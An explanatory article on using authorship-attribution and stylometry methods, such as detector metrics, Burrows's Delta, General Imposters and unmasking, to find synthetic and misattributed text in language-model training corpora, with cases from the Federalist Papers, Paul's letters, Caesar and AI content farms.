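# Authorship attribution methods for finding synthetic and misattributed text in training corpora

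## What has to be checked in a training corpus

Authorship attribution is the task of working out who wrote a text, usually by comparing its style with the writing of known candidates. Literary scholars and historians developed it on disputed plays, letters and scriptures, and forensic linguists later used it in criminal cases. It now has a new use in checking the text used to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Training collections are enormous, and nobody recorded who wrote most of the text in them. Some of it is synthetic, meaning that a language model wrote it. Some is misattributed, meaning that it carries a wrong author or date, whether a person or a model wrote it. Curators, who assemble or clean these collections, have reason to look for both. Training models on the output of earlier models, generation after generation, can reduce their diversity and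 accuracy (model collapse), and a wrong date spoils any experiment on what a model could have known at a given time.

### From web page to training text

A pretraining corpus is the collection of text on which developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). It is too large for anyone to read, so programs do nearly all the selecting. Much of the raw material comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a report for Mozilla, Baack (2024) reviewed 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used a filtered version of Common Crawl. Common Crawl supplied more than 80% of the tokens in the training corpus of GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI made ChatGPT.

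Common Crawl archives only part of the web, and only part of each site it covers. It ranks web domains by harmonic centrality and archives more pages from those with higher scores. A domain's score is the sum, over all other domains, of one divided by the number of links separating the two, so a domain that many others reach in one or two links scores high. Each monthly crawl that Baack examined fetched three to five billion addresses, about half of which earlier crawls had already fetched. The archive misses any version of a page that existed only between two crawls. Developers download either the HTML of each page, with some metadata, or the plain text that Common Crawl extracts from it.

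*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, documents the rest of the process, with counts at each stage. The institute started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls and used a program called Resiliparse to extract the readable text from the HTML. Filters then removed pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and pages in languages other than English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Deleting exact copies cut that to 12.8 billion. The institute then used a method called MinHash to group pages whose wording largely overlaps, and kept only the page with the latest crawl date from each group, which left 9.8 billion. Finally, it deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, such as headers and footers, within the remaining documents, which left 9.7 billion.

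The institute also trained a small classifier to score each page for quality, and used the scores to decide which pages to drop and which to repeat. The classifier was trained on four datasets, three of which (OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat and WildChat) consist largely of chatbot output, as examples of good text. It might well score synthetic pages higher than human ones. This is only a suspicion, but it means a quality score can't be treated as evidence that a human wrote the page.

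No step in this sequence checks who wrote a page, and several steps destroy the evidence. Bylines and dates often sit in a page's header, its footer or its hidden HTML tags. The recipe in *CuraWeb* (2026), another corpus built from Common Crawl, removes headers and footers as noise, along with advertisements. *CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its own pipeline with four well-known ones (C4, DCLM, FineWeb and Nemotron-CC) and finds that none of them extracts page metadata. It reports that publication dates are "not retained by existing pipelines", and recovers them by running a second extraction tool, Trafilatura, over the original HTML. The same tool can recover an author's name where the page declares one, so a curator who still has the HTML and enough computing power to process it again can reverse the loss.

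Removing near-copies does subtler damage because it can leave a text under the wrong byline. Suppose a magazine published an article in 2012 and a scraper site copied it in 2024 under a new byline. The two pages differ only in their headers, so they are the kind of pair the institute wanted to merge, and a rule that keeps the latest crawl can easily keep the scraper's version.

Curators sometimes remove provenance information on purpose. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) deleted library ownership stamps, publishers' imprint lines and editors' credits from scanned books so that its model would have no knowledge of later times. The deletions made sense for that purpose, but they also removed what a bibliographer would look at first.

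### Four questions about a document

Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, divide the field into attributing human text to its author, detecting machine text, identifying the model that produced it, and recognising text that people and models wrote together. A curator's questions are slightly different, because documents in a corpus often come with a name and a date attached. The curator needs to know whether a machine wrote the document and, if so, which model, whether the named author is the real one, and whether the stated date is right. People often confuse these questions, but the answer to one seldom settles another.

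Waugh (2026), in *Staff journalists sacked and misleadingly replaced with AI writers*, reported that the new owner of three gaming sites, The Escapist, Videogamer and Esports Insider, had fired human staff and installed AI writers with invented pictures and biographies. One of these AI writers was Brian Merrygold. For an article signed by Merrygold, the question is whether a machine wrote it. Comparing the article with Merrygold's earlier work would be pointless because Merrygold is not a real person.

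One thing to check is which model was used to write or edit a text. A small Florida newspaper ran a column under the name Ervin B. Hoskins, warning Americans about war with Iran. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) reports that Hoskins was one of seven fictitious authors in an Iran-based operation that placed almost 100 articles, and that its operators used ChatGPT to revise the English. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, exposed the operation, but a curator who has only the column would have to infer the model from the wording. Strictly, a revised column is model-edited rather than synthetic text, so there is no clear yes or no answer to whether a machine wrote it.

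Christina Warren is a real writer who worked for The Unofficial Apple Weblog (TUAW) until 2009. In 2024, new articles began to appear there under her name after a company bought the dead site's address without its archive. Warren told 404 Media that the new owners had run old articles through a summarisation tool and published the results under the names of real writers who had not written them. The owners admitted to rewriting the archive but did not say whether they used AI. Warren therefore certainly did not write the new articles, and a machine very probably did. Some of the dates were also impossible. Warren pointed out in Engadget's *Apple blog TUAW returns as an AI content farm* (2024) that the site credited her with articles from 2004, three years before she started there. After that report appeared, the owners changed "Christina Warren" to "Mary Brown". Crawls from before and after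 the change could therefore hold the same article under two names, and the latest-copy rule would keep the version credited to Mary Brown.

Checking a single claimed name, as with Warren, is called authorship verification. The task is to decide whether a given author wrote a text when the true author may be anyone. Attribution in the narrow sense picks from a list of candidates, and if the true author is not on the list, it gives a wrong name with no sign of the error.

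The date of each document has to be checked. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, gathered about 3.1 billion words of Polish from before the end of 1918 to train models with no later knowledge, and at first trusted the dates in library catalogues. The collection turned out to include a pamphlet about negotiations with the Supreme Belarusian Council in the spring of 1920. It had passed every automatic check, and Kocur found it only by reading borderline documents by hand. Nothing about the pamphlet suggests machine generation or a false author. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) reports another dating error, in which 28 files of Federal Reserve minutes were stored under the date of a conference call, between 3 and 66 days before the minutes became public. Such an error is enough to give away answers in a test of whether a model can forecast interest rates.

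### What scholars of false attribution can use besides style

False bylines are far older than the web. A pseudepigraphon is a work that carries the name of someone who did not write it. The term covers forgeries as well as letters that disciples wrote in good faith in a dead teacher's name. A standard example is the Book of Daniel. In its second half, a Jewish exile in Babylon in the sixth century BCE describes visions of future empires, but most critical scholars date the finished book to the 160s BCE.

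Scholars support a late date for the Book of Daniel with three kinds of evidence besides style. Manuscripts set a latest possible date, since the oldest surviving copies, from the Dead Sea Scrolls, go back to the late second century BCE. The lack of earlier citations suggests that the book was not written long before then. References to it begin only in the second century BCE, and Ben Sira left Daniel out when he went through Israel's heroes and prophets in about 180 BCE. The third kind is anachronism, or knowledge that the claimed author could not have had. The visions closely follow the wars of the Greek kings down to Antiochus IV, who persecuted the Jews in the 160s BCE, and then go wrong about where he died. A reader who believes in prophecy can resist the argument from anachronism up to the point where the predictions fail, and silence in the surviving sources is weak evidence taken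 alone. But the three kinds of evidence are independent, and they agree.

Curators of web text have poor substitutes for most of the evidence scholars use to attribute a text, such as old manuscripts, citations and the author's other writing. The closest substitute for an old manuscript is an early crawl date, because a page that Common Crawl archived in 2015 cannot come from a chatbot released in 2022. Curators lose this evidence if they keep only the latest copy of each page. Links serve as the web's citations, but they are lost when the HTML is removed. The author's other writing may be missing because Common Crawl only samples each site.

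Anachronism survives best because it is in the wording itself. Kocur searched 298,102 files for words and phrases that should not occur before 1919, and found "hitler" in 331 of them. The catalogue's date field had flagged none of the 13 scans that came from lending collections of modern editions. But the word search produces both false positives and misses. Kocur dropped "stalin" from the list because it was a surname in the press of 1914. An encyclopedia's "1989" was a scanning error for 1289, and a comic story from 1905 was set in 1953. The search missed the 1920 pamphlet, which had two telltale dates and a share of newer spellings just under the cut-off. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, filtered their English corpus with a classifier for anachronistic word sequences, but information about the United Nations and the division of Germany still reached their model,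 which was meant to contain nothing from after 1930.

Checking for anachronisms does little to identify synthetic text on today's web, because a chatbot writing in 2026 about 2026 doesn't produce any. For a single page stripped of its HTML, the curator must rely mostly on the wording and on programs that score it.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

A detector gives each document a score for signs of machine authorship. The curator picks a threshold and flags everything above it. Suppose a collection holds 100 documents, ten of them synthetic, and a detector sorts them as follows (the figures are invented):

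| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Human-written | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of texts in the collection that are synthetic, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of synthetic texts that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are synthetic, here 8 of 17, or about 47%. A curator who deleted everything flagged would therefore delete more human documents than synthetic ones, even though the detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate sound decent. Precision also falls as synthetic text gets rarer, even if the detector stays the same. Accuracy is misleading here, since this detector classifies 89 documents correctly and a program that never flagged anything would classify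 90 correctly. In a real corpus, the curator sees only the bottom row of the table.

Papers on detectors often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on choosing a single threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest. The area under it equals the probability that a random synthetic text scores above a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

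Ten synthetic and 90 human texts form 900 synthetic-human pairs. A detector that scores all ten synthetic texts above 81 of the human ones and below the other nine orders 810 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.90. That looks good, but the nine highest-scoring texts are all human, so any threshold that leaves at least one of them unflagged misses all the synthetic text. A second detector scores eight of the synthetic texts above every human text and the other two above 45 of the 90. It also orders 810 pairs correctly (720 + 45 + 45), for the same AUROC of 0.90, but it can catch 80% of the synthetic text with no false positives.

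AUROC cannot separate the two because it averages sensitivity over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, and a curator can tolerate only the low end. *Olmo 3* describes a pool of 9.7 billion web documents. In a pool that size, a false-positive rate of 1% could mean as many as 97 million wrongly flagged documents. Yet the part of the curve between 0 and 1% contributes at most 0.01 to the area, so a detector that catches nothing there can still have an AUROC of 0.99. Sensitivity at a stated low false-positive rate is a more useful figure. AUROC also doesn't show which kinds of human text score high. If the nine in the first example were all legal notices, deleting them could strip the corpus of legal notices, but the AUROC would be 0.90 whether or not they were.

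## Comparing a disputed text with known authors

A detector estimates only whether a machine wrote a text. To work out which person wrote it, a curator needs stylometry, the measurement of writing style. Most stylometric methods compare how often different writers use particular words or strings of letters. Scholars have usually had thousands of words from each candidate author, but many web pages contain far fewer.

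### Why "upon" is better evidence than "war"

The *Federalist Papers* are 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under a shared pseudonym in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the US Constitution. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) counted words in 48 texts by Hamilton and 50 by Madison to find out who wrote which essays. "War" never appears in 23 of the Hamilton texts but appears more than 14 times per thousand words in another, because its rate depends on the subject, such as armies or elections. The rate of "upon" is far steadier. Hamilton used it about three times per thousand words, and Madison used it about once in six thousand.

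"Upon" is a function word, one of the articles, prepositions, conjunctions and similar small words that hold a sentence together. Writers use these words whatever the subject and rarely think about choosing them. Many are so common that a few pages are enough for a usable count.

Mosteller and Wallace chose words and weights using about half of the texts, then tested how well different kinds of word distinguished the two men in the other half. Four more meaningful words ("innovation", "language", "vigor" and "voice") separated the men's averages by 2.7 standard deviations in the first half but only 0.9 in the second. For the common function words the separation fell from 3.5 to 2.5, and for "upon" it rose slightly. Mosteller and Wallace were wary of pronouns and auxiliary verbs, which are function words but depend on the subject. An essay about a president, for example, will use "his" often.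 For this reason, many later studies, including *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026), drop pronouns before comparing texts.

Jeong and Rockova (2025), in *From Small to Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison with modern software on the 65 essays that are certainly by Hamilton or Madison alone. They hid each essay in turn and predicted its author from the rest. With function words removed, a standard statistical classifier got ten wrong, little better than answering "Hamilton" every time (14 wrong). With 145 words from Mosteller and Wallace's lists, it got two wrong. This slightly overstates how well those lists work, because Mosteller and Wallace chose some of the words to separate these same two authors.

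Jeong and Rockova also tried embeddings, the strings of numbers in which language models encode a text. A different classifier using embeddings from GPT-4 got 17 of the 65 wrong. They attribute this to embeddings placing words of similar meaning close together, which blurs the difference between "upon" and "on". Without further training, the embeddings a curator may already have for a whole corpus are a poor measure of style.

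The main alternative to counting whole words is counting sequences of characters. A program counts every string of, say, three or four consecutive characters in the text, including spaces and punctuation. The counts reflect function words, word endings, spelling and comma use all at once. They also help with languages in which words change form a lot. Ancient Greek, for example, has seventeen forms of "the" (Savoy 2026, *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts*), so a whole-word count divides the uses of one word among many separate entries. Savoy cautions that the results are hard to explain, because nobody can say what frequent use of "ui" means. A text's topic can also still affect character counts, since a topic word such as "war" is itself a three-character string.

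### Burrows's Delta

John Burrows, a literary scholar, published the best-known method for combining such counts in 2002. It is called Delta, and it needs nothing beyond arithmetic:

1. Find the commonest words in a reference collection. Burrows originally used 150, according to *More than Word Frequencies* (2012), and later studies have used anything from 50 to 1,000.
2. Work out how often each word occurs per thousand words in the disputed text and in each candidate's known writing.
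3. Convert each rate to a z-score, which is the rate minus the reference mean, divided by the reference standard deviation. A z-score of +1 means that the writer uses the word one standard deviation more than is usual.
4. For each candidate, take the difference between the two z-scores for every word, ignore its sign, and average over all the words. That average is Delta.
5. Name the candidate with the smallest Delta.

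For *n* words, Δ = (1/*n*) Σ |*z*(disputed text) − *z*(candidate)|. In this invented example with three words, each cell for a text gives the rate per thousand words and then the z-score.

| Word | Reference mean (standard deviation) | Disputed text | Author A | Author B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 (10) | 70, z = +1 | 65, z = +0.5 | 50, z = −1 |
| of | 30 (5) | 25, z = −1 | 27.5, z = −0.5 | 35, z = +1 |
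| and | 28 (4) | 30, z = +0.5 | 32, z = +1 | 26, z = −0.5 |

Author A differs from the disputed text by 0.5 on every word, so Delta is 0.5. Author B differs by 2, 2 and 1, so Delta is 5/3, or about 1.67. The method attributes the text to A, who has the lower Delta.

*Automatic Authorship Attribution in the Work of Tirso de Molina* (2023) explains that z-scores keep the most frequent words from dominating the comparison. B's raw rates differ from the disputed text's by 20, 10 and 4, so "the" accounts for well over half of the total difference. With z-scores, it accounts for two fifths. Subtracting one z-score from another cancels out the reference mean, so only the standard deviations determine how much weight each word gets. A curator who takes them from the wrong kind of text, such as novels when the disputed text is a product review, will give the words the wrong weights.

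Researchers have proposed many variants, most of which keep the word counts but measure distance differently. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, tested two new variants on literary texts in English, German, French and Russian, and one consistently matched or beat the original. They also split each distance into the contribution of each word, so a curator can see whether a match depends on "of" and "but" or on a word that belongs to the topic.

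Averaging over many words matters because any single word can mislead. Nearly all scholars think that one person wrote both the Gospel of Luke and the Acts of the Apostles, which are about the same length. Savoy counts the Greek word *te* ("and") nine times in the Gospel and 151 times in Acts. Some scholars have taken such gaps as evidence of two authors, but Savoy ran Delta with word lists of eleven different sizes and concluded that the two books share an author. Copying may explain some of the gap, since about 65% of the Gospel has parallels in Mark or Matthew.

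### The Federalist Papers

Mosteller and Wallace wanted odds of authorship rather than a distance like Delta's. Hamilton and Madison had left conflicting lists of which Federalist essays each had written, leaving twelve in dispute. Simple measures such as sentence length didn't help, because the undisputed essays average 34.55 words per sentence for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison.

Mosteller and Wallace gathered about 94,000 words of text by Hamilton and 114,000 by Madison, some of it from outside the *Federalist*. They started with 165 promising words and kept 30. For each word, they estimated how often each man used it, then calculated how probable its count in a disputed essay would be at each man's rate. Bayes' theorem then gives the updated odds of authorship, which equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities.

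They illustrate the step with "also", supposing that Hamilton uses it 0.25 times per thousand words, Madison uses it 0.5 times, and a 2,000-word essay contains it four times. The probability of exactly four is 0.00158 if Hamilton wrote the essay and 0.0153 if Madison did, so the count shifts the odds towards Madison by a factor of about ten. A reader who began at 999 to 1 for Hamilton should still favour him by about 100 to 1. But the ratios for 30 words, each modest, can multiply to a figure large enough to outweigh almost any starting odds.

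Multiplying like this can easily lead to overconfidence, and much of the paper is about preventing that. Words chosen because they seem to separate two authors probably separate them less well than they seem to, so Mosteller and Wallace moved the estimated rates closer together. For "also", they changed the rates from about 0.28 and 0.70 to 0.31 and 0.67. They also accounted for some words clustering in certain essays. Ignoring this inflated the odds for one known Hamilton essay by a factor of about 22,000.

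Mosteller and Wallace attributed all twelve disputed essays to Madison. The weakest odds were 80 to 1, for No. 55, and the next weakest were 800 to 1, for No. 56. Some of the others were millions to one before adjustment. Mosteller and Wallace did not take these odds literally, because no model covers every way of being wrong, and they thought even thousands to one might be a bit extreme. A simpler analysis gives a better idea of accuracy because it was tested on 48 held-out texts of known authorship. It classified all of them correctly, though it slightly favoured Hamilton as the author of No. 55.

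Joseph Rudman, the study's most persistent critic, thinks its texts were handled carelessly. Rudman (2012) objects that some of the Madison material dates from 20 years later and that some has turned out not to be Madison's. *The Non-Traditional Case for the Authorship of the Twelve Disputed "Federalist" Papers* adds that the notebook of decisions about quotations, numerals and the like is lost, so nobody can repeat the study exactly. Later studies don't fully answer his criticisms. Jeong and Rockova's best model also attributes the disputed essays to Madison, but their text comes from Project Gutenberg, whose editions Rudman criticises for mixing several printed versions.

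Rudman also argues that many of the twelve, perhaps all, were joint work. The study's odds overstate the strength of its evidence against this. Most scholars think that Hamilton and Madison wrote Nos. 18 and 19 together, yet the method scored both strongly for Madison. Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison wrote most of the text in these two essays. They may well be right, but then an essay can score strongly for Madison even if Hamilton wrote part of it. The study is therefore good evidence that Madison was the main author of the disputed essays, but much weaker evidence that he was the only one.

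### The letters of Paul

Thirteen letters in the New Testament name Paul as their author. According to *Authorship of Pauline epistles revisited* (Savoy, 2019), scholars accept anywhere from four to all thirteen as genuine, and most accept seven. Much of the argument concerns the Pastoral Letters (1 and 2 Timothy and Titus), which most scholars think someone else wrote in Paul's name. The case rests partly on style, but the Pastorals also describe a more organised church than the accepted letters do and use different religious language.

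Paul's letters provide very little text to work with. The four that even the strictest critics accept as his (Romans, 1 and 2 Corinthians and Galatians) total about 20,700 words of Greek, less than a fifth of what Mosteller and Wallace had for Madison. Galatians has only 2,231. There is also no second author with a known body of work to compare with Paul, as Mosteller and Wallace could compare Hamilton with Madison.

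Several studies distinguish the Pastorals from Paul's other letters. One measure of unique vocabulary gave 46% for the Pastorals and between 30% and 34% for each of the others, though a change of subject can also produce unusual vocabulary. David Mealand's *The Extent of the Pauline Corpus* gives a stronger result, based on 19 features of style. Samples from the same letter usually grouped together, and letters known to be by different authors usually separated, so the method passed a basic check. The Pastorals separated from the main letters in one direction, and Colossians and Ephesians in another. Savoy, using Delta and a second distance measure, also found that the three Pastorals formed their own group.

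These methods can also separate letters that nearly everyone accepts as Paul's. In Savoy's results, 1 Thessalonians is grouped with 2 Thessalonians, apart from Romans and Corinthians, although its authorship is hardly disputed. Falling outside the main group therefore can't prove that a letter is false.

The philosopher Anthony Kenny came to almost the opposite view, doubting only Titus. He saw no reason why one "unusually versatile author" could not have written the other twelve letters. *Paul's Style and the Problem of the Pastoral Letters* (2025) describes how Kenny ranked the letters by how well they fit the whole set on 99 features. 2 Timothy came third, and the undisputed 1 Corinthians came second to last. Jermo van Nes later re-examined many of the supposed differences in the Pastorals and found that most were not statistically significant.

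*Paul's Style and the Problem of the Pastoral Letters*, by a New Testament scholar and a mathematician, takes this side too. It criticises Mealand for using a test that assumes normally distributed data after six of the original 25 features had failed a check for normality. Its own analysis counts 18 ways of conducting a letter instead of features of vocabulary or grammar. It measures how these vary across the seven accepted letters and finds few significant departures in the Pastorals.

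That result is weaker than it seems. With so few words, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance, and someone writing in Paul's name would have tried to copy how he conducts a letter. But Paul also used secretaries, which could make his genuine letters differ. Style alone supports only the conclusion that the Pastorals resemble one another and differ from Romans and Corinthians. Deciding whether a different author is the reason depends mostly on the historical and theological arguments.

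### What limits the comparison

Two-author tests on essays of a couple of thousand words are the easy case, and accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy on a short web page with a hundred possible authors. Savoy warns that attribution becomes difficult when texts are clearly shorter than 5,000 words. Schmidt, Gorovaia and Yamshchikov (2024), in *Sui Generis*, give the usual requirement as about 1,000 words. Both cite the same researcher, Maciej Eder, so a single safe minimum probably doesn't exist.

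Word rates are less reliable in short texts, and the effect can be roughly calculated. Suppose a writer's true rate for "the" is 60 per thousand words. In a text of 5,000 words, chance alone moves the measured rate by about 3.4 per thousand (one standard deviation). In 500 words it moves the rate by about 11, which is more than the standard deviation between texts in the worked example. The problem is worse for rarer words. At Hamilton's rate for "upon", a 2,000-word essay would contain the word six times on average, and the chance of finding none is about one in 400. In a 300-word web page that chance is about 40%, so the word's absence is almost no evidence about who wrote the page.

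The strength of the evidence depends on which words a text contains as well as on its length. Federalist No. 50 has only about 1,100 words, but it contains many that help distinguish the candidate authors, and it scored far more strongly for Madison than No. 55, which is nearly twice as long. A curator can't know in advance whether a disputed text will contain many such words.

The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that a wrong one will match the disputed text best. Suppose each wrong candidate has a 2% chance of matching more closely than the true author, independently of the others. The method is then right 98% of the time with two candidates, 92% with five, about 65% with 22, and about 14% with 100. These figures are invented, and real candidates are not independent, but they show why the near-perfect scores on Hamilton and Madison don't carry over to a large site. Schmidt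 and colleagues ran a harder test on Latin sermons, with passages of about 250 and 500 words and between 5 and 22 candidates. Of the four leading 2024 chatbots they tried, only GPT-4o did well enough in preliminary trials to be worth testing further on attribution.

Researchers can mistake the effects of genre for an author's style. Libby (2015) argued that earlier New Testament studies that never tested for genre had almost certainly confused the two. This can also happen with web text, where one journalist's product reviews may resemble another journalist's reviews more than they resemble the first journalist's obituaries. The best protection is to compare texts of the same genre, or at least to include several kinds of writing by each candidate. Mosteller and Wallace included several kinds, and their method worked on essays both in and outside the *Federalist*.

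Differences in period cause similar trouble, because common words go in and out of fashion. Most people now write "on" where Hamilton wrote "upon", so a modern blogger's use of "upon" resembles Madison's. If one candidate wrote decades before the others, Delta will partly measure the change in the language. Wrong dates in a corpus can therefore spoil an attribution even when every byline in the comparison set is correct.

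Editors change small words too. Hamilton added a "whilst", one of the words most typical of Madison, to No. 51 when preparing the essays for book publication. The book edition of No. 58 dropped an "upon" that had been in the newspaper, and restoring that one word cuts the odds for Madison by a factor of about 16. Ancient copyists also made changes, such as expanding "Jesus" to "Lord Jesus". A chatbot asked to polish a whole article can change far more, so a comparison run on the Ervin B. Hoskins column, for instance, would partly measure ChatGPT's style.

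Translation replaces every function word. The King James Bible has one word for "the" where the Greek has seventeen forms, and the translators decided how often to use it. The Latin collection that Schmidt and colleagues used lists Origen and Basil of Caesarea as separate authors, but both wrote in Greek, and Rufinus translated both into Latin. A method that relied on function words might easily take the two for one person. A curator should therefore compare translations only with other translations, and allow for the possibility that the method may identify the translator instead of the author.

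The last limit is inherent in the procedure, because Delta always names the candidate with the smallest distance, even when the true author isn't on the list. If Author A were missing from the worked example, Delta would name Author B at 1.67, although B differs from the disputed text on every word. Percentages that must add up to 100 across the listed candidates only hide this problem, because they leave no share for an unlisted author. The *Federalist* odds have the same weakness, since they compare only Hamilton and Madison.

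Delta would attribute each new article on the revived TUAW site to one of the old staff writers, even though the articles were probably machine-written. A large distance to the closest candidate suggests that the true author may not be on the list, but Delta has no built-in cut-off for "too far", and short texts produce large distances even when the true author is on the list. Verification methods are meant to provide that cut-off.

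## Deciding when the true author may be none of the candidates

Burrows's Delta cannot settle who wrote a pseudepigraphon, a text written under a false name, because the real author may be someone whose other writing is lost. Koppel, Schler and Bonchek-Dokow (2007), in *Measuring Differentiability*, explain why this possibility makes verification harder than choosing between two candidates. A program needs samples of both Shakespeare and Marlowe to decide between them, but to decide whether Shakespeare wrote a play at all, it would need a representative sample of writing by everyone else, which nobody can assemble.

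The obvious substitute is a line-up, in which a program compares the disputed text with the work of the claimed author and a few similar writers, and accepts the claim if none of the others fits better. Koppel and colleagues tested 21 nineteenth-century books against each of their ten authors this way. The method accepted 19 of the 20 true pairings, but also 64 of the 189 false ones. If the true author is outside the line-up and writes a little more like Melville than like Hawthorne or Cooper, the program will wrongly accept Melville as the author.

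### The General Imposters method

Koppel and Winter, in *Determining if two documents are written by the same author*, made the line-up stricter by running it many times, each time with only part of the evidence. Kestemont, Stover and colleagues (2016), in *Authenticating the Writings of Julius Caesar*, describe the version now called General Imposters:

1. Collect known writing by the claimed author and by a pool of decoys (the "imposters"), who should be similar writers who certainly did not write the disputed text.
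2. Count the same features in every text, such as words or short strings of characters.
3. Pick a random subset of the features and a random subset of the decoys.
4. Using only those features, check whether the disputed text is closer to the claimed author than to every decoy picked.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The score is the share of rounds that the claimed author wins.
6. Accept the claim if the score is above a threshold, chosen beforehand on texts whose authors are known.

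The stylometry program stylo runs 100 rounds by default and drops half the features in each (Clérice and Glaise, 2023, *Twenty-One Pseudo-Chrysostoms and More*). Dropping features helps because a chance resemblance usually depends on a few words and disappears in the rounds that leave them out, while a resemblance that runs through someone's whole style remains. If the true author is missing, the claimed author should lose many rounds to one decoy or another, so the method can reject every candidate. A score of 0.9 means only that the claimed author won 90 of 100 rounds, not that the probability of authorship is 90%.

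Kestemont and colleagues tested the method on six sets of modern texts from PAN, an annual competition in text forensics. PAN scored programs by multiplying AUROC by c@1, a form of accuracy that gives partial credit for unanswered cases. A program with 70 right answers, 10 wrong and 20 blank gets a c@1 of 0.84, because the blanks count as if it had got 70% of them right. Random guessing gives a product of about 0.25. The best version of General Imposters scored 0.94 on Dutch essays but only 0.35 on English essays, where the best competitor had scored 0.51.

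Kestemont and colleagues suspect that their decoys caused the poor English result. They took the decoys from the other texts in the same set, and some may have been too close in subject to the disputed essay. Other researchers have gathered decoys from the web, but they risk including the claimed author's own writing and counting it as someone else's. A curator whose corpus has unreliable bylines runs the same risk.

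### Unmasking

Koppel and Schler introduced a different method, unmasking, in 2004. It grew out of a failure. A program using common words could tell Hawthorne's *The House of the Seven Gables* from his other work with more than 98% accuracy, about as well as it could tell it from Melville's or Cooper's. On that evidence Hawthorne did not write his own novel. But a handful of words did nearly all the work, including "he", which is commoner in *The Scarlet Letter*, and "she", which is commoner in *Gables*. Koppel and Schler reasoned that two books by one author differ in a few words, while books by different authors differ in many. The method therefore measures how fast the difference disappears as the program loses its most useful words:

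1. Cut the disputed book and the claimed author's known work into chunks of at least 500 words.
2. Take the 250 commonest words, train a classifier to tell the two sets of chunks apart, and measure its accuracy on chunks it has not seen.
3. Delete the six words that helped most, three typical of each side.
4. Train and measure again, for about ten rounds in all.
5. Pass the resulting curve of accuracies to a second classifier, trained on curves from books of known authorship. A sudden drop points to a single author.

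On the same 21 books, unmasking recognised 19 of the 20 true pairings and rejected 181 of the 189 false ones. It missed Shaw's *Pygmalion* and attributed Charlotte Brontë's *The Professor* to both of her sisters. Accepting a pairing only when the line-up gave the same result removed all eight false acceptances but also lost one more true pairing. These are very good results, but the 20 true pairings involve only 13 distinct comparisons, and the results depend on the settings. When Koppel and colleagues started from 1,000 words instead of 250, the method recognised only 11 of the 20.

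Koppel and colleagues also applied unmasking to 524 legal opinions published by Ben Ish Chai, the leading rabbi of Baghdad in the late nineteenth century. He claimed to have found them in an archive, but historians believed he had written them himself. The researchers compared them with 509 opinions he acknowledged and with the work of four other rabbis. The accuracy curve for his acknowledged opinions fell far below the other four. The first features removed were his standard sign-offs, which differed between the two collections.

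Unmasking needs a lot of text, so a curator cannot use it on one article. The shortest of the 21 books gave 38 chunks, or at least 19,000 words. The method could work on everything published under one byline. For example, a curator could compare all the new "Christina Warren" articles on the revived TUAW site with those she wrote before 2009.

### Caesar, Chrysostom and Dante

Five commentaries describe Julius Caesar's campaigns. Caesar certainly wrote the *Civil War* and the first seven books of the *Gallic War*. Scholars usually credit the eighth book to his general Aulus Hirtius. The other three commentaries cover wars in Alexandria, Africa and Spain, and their authorship was already uncertain in antiquity. The biographer Suetonius reported that some people credited them to Hirtius and others to a general called Oppius. Hirtius claimed in a letter to have continued the story to the end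 of Caesar's life.

Kestemont and colleagues first tested General Imposters on other Latin prose cut into 1,000-word slices, where its best versions had c@1 scores in the upper nineties. They then sliced the commentaries the same way and compared each slice with Caesar, Hirtius and each of the three disputed works. The first three slices of the *Alexandrian War* grouped with Caesar and the rest with Hirtius. The *African War* and *Spanish War* matched neither man closely enough for an attribution, and the researchers think two other authors probably wrote them.

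The split in the *Alexandrian War* is the most convincing result. Two classicists, Gaertner and Hausburg, had already argued from a long manual study that chapters 1 to 21 came from Caesar, and the computational analysis found a break in about the same place. Gaertner and Hausburg disagree with Kestemont and colleagues about the remainder, for which they see Hirtius only as an editor. The evidence for that part is weaker because the sample of Hirtius's style is a single book. Some of Caesar's own slices also fell into a mixed group, which Kestemont and colleagues explain by his habit of reusing his officers' reports. He probably did reuse them, but the same explanation could be used to explain away almost any slice that failed to match.

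The problem is larger for John Chrysostom, a Greek preacher who died in 407. More than a thousand surviving works are falsely attributed to him. In 1981 the scholar Sever Voicu reviewed proposals that sorted 88 of them into 21 groups, each supposedly by one unknown writer. Many groups contain only two texts, too few for General Imposters, so Clérice and Glaise trained a neural network to compare texts in pairs. It converts each text into a short list of numbers, based on common words, the beginnings and endings of words, and part-of-speech sequences, then measures the distance between the two lists. Clérice and Glaise left out punctuation because modern editors had added it.

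The network's AUROC was 0.845, so it ranks a same-author pair above a different-author pair about 85% of the time. Clérice and Glaise report that its results supported a significant portion of the proposed groups and gave reasons to doubt two. Results this accurate can strengthen a grouping that theology or manuscript history already supports, but they are too weak to establish one alone. A curator could use the same approach to test whether one writer, or one machine, produced the articles under several invented bylines.

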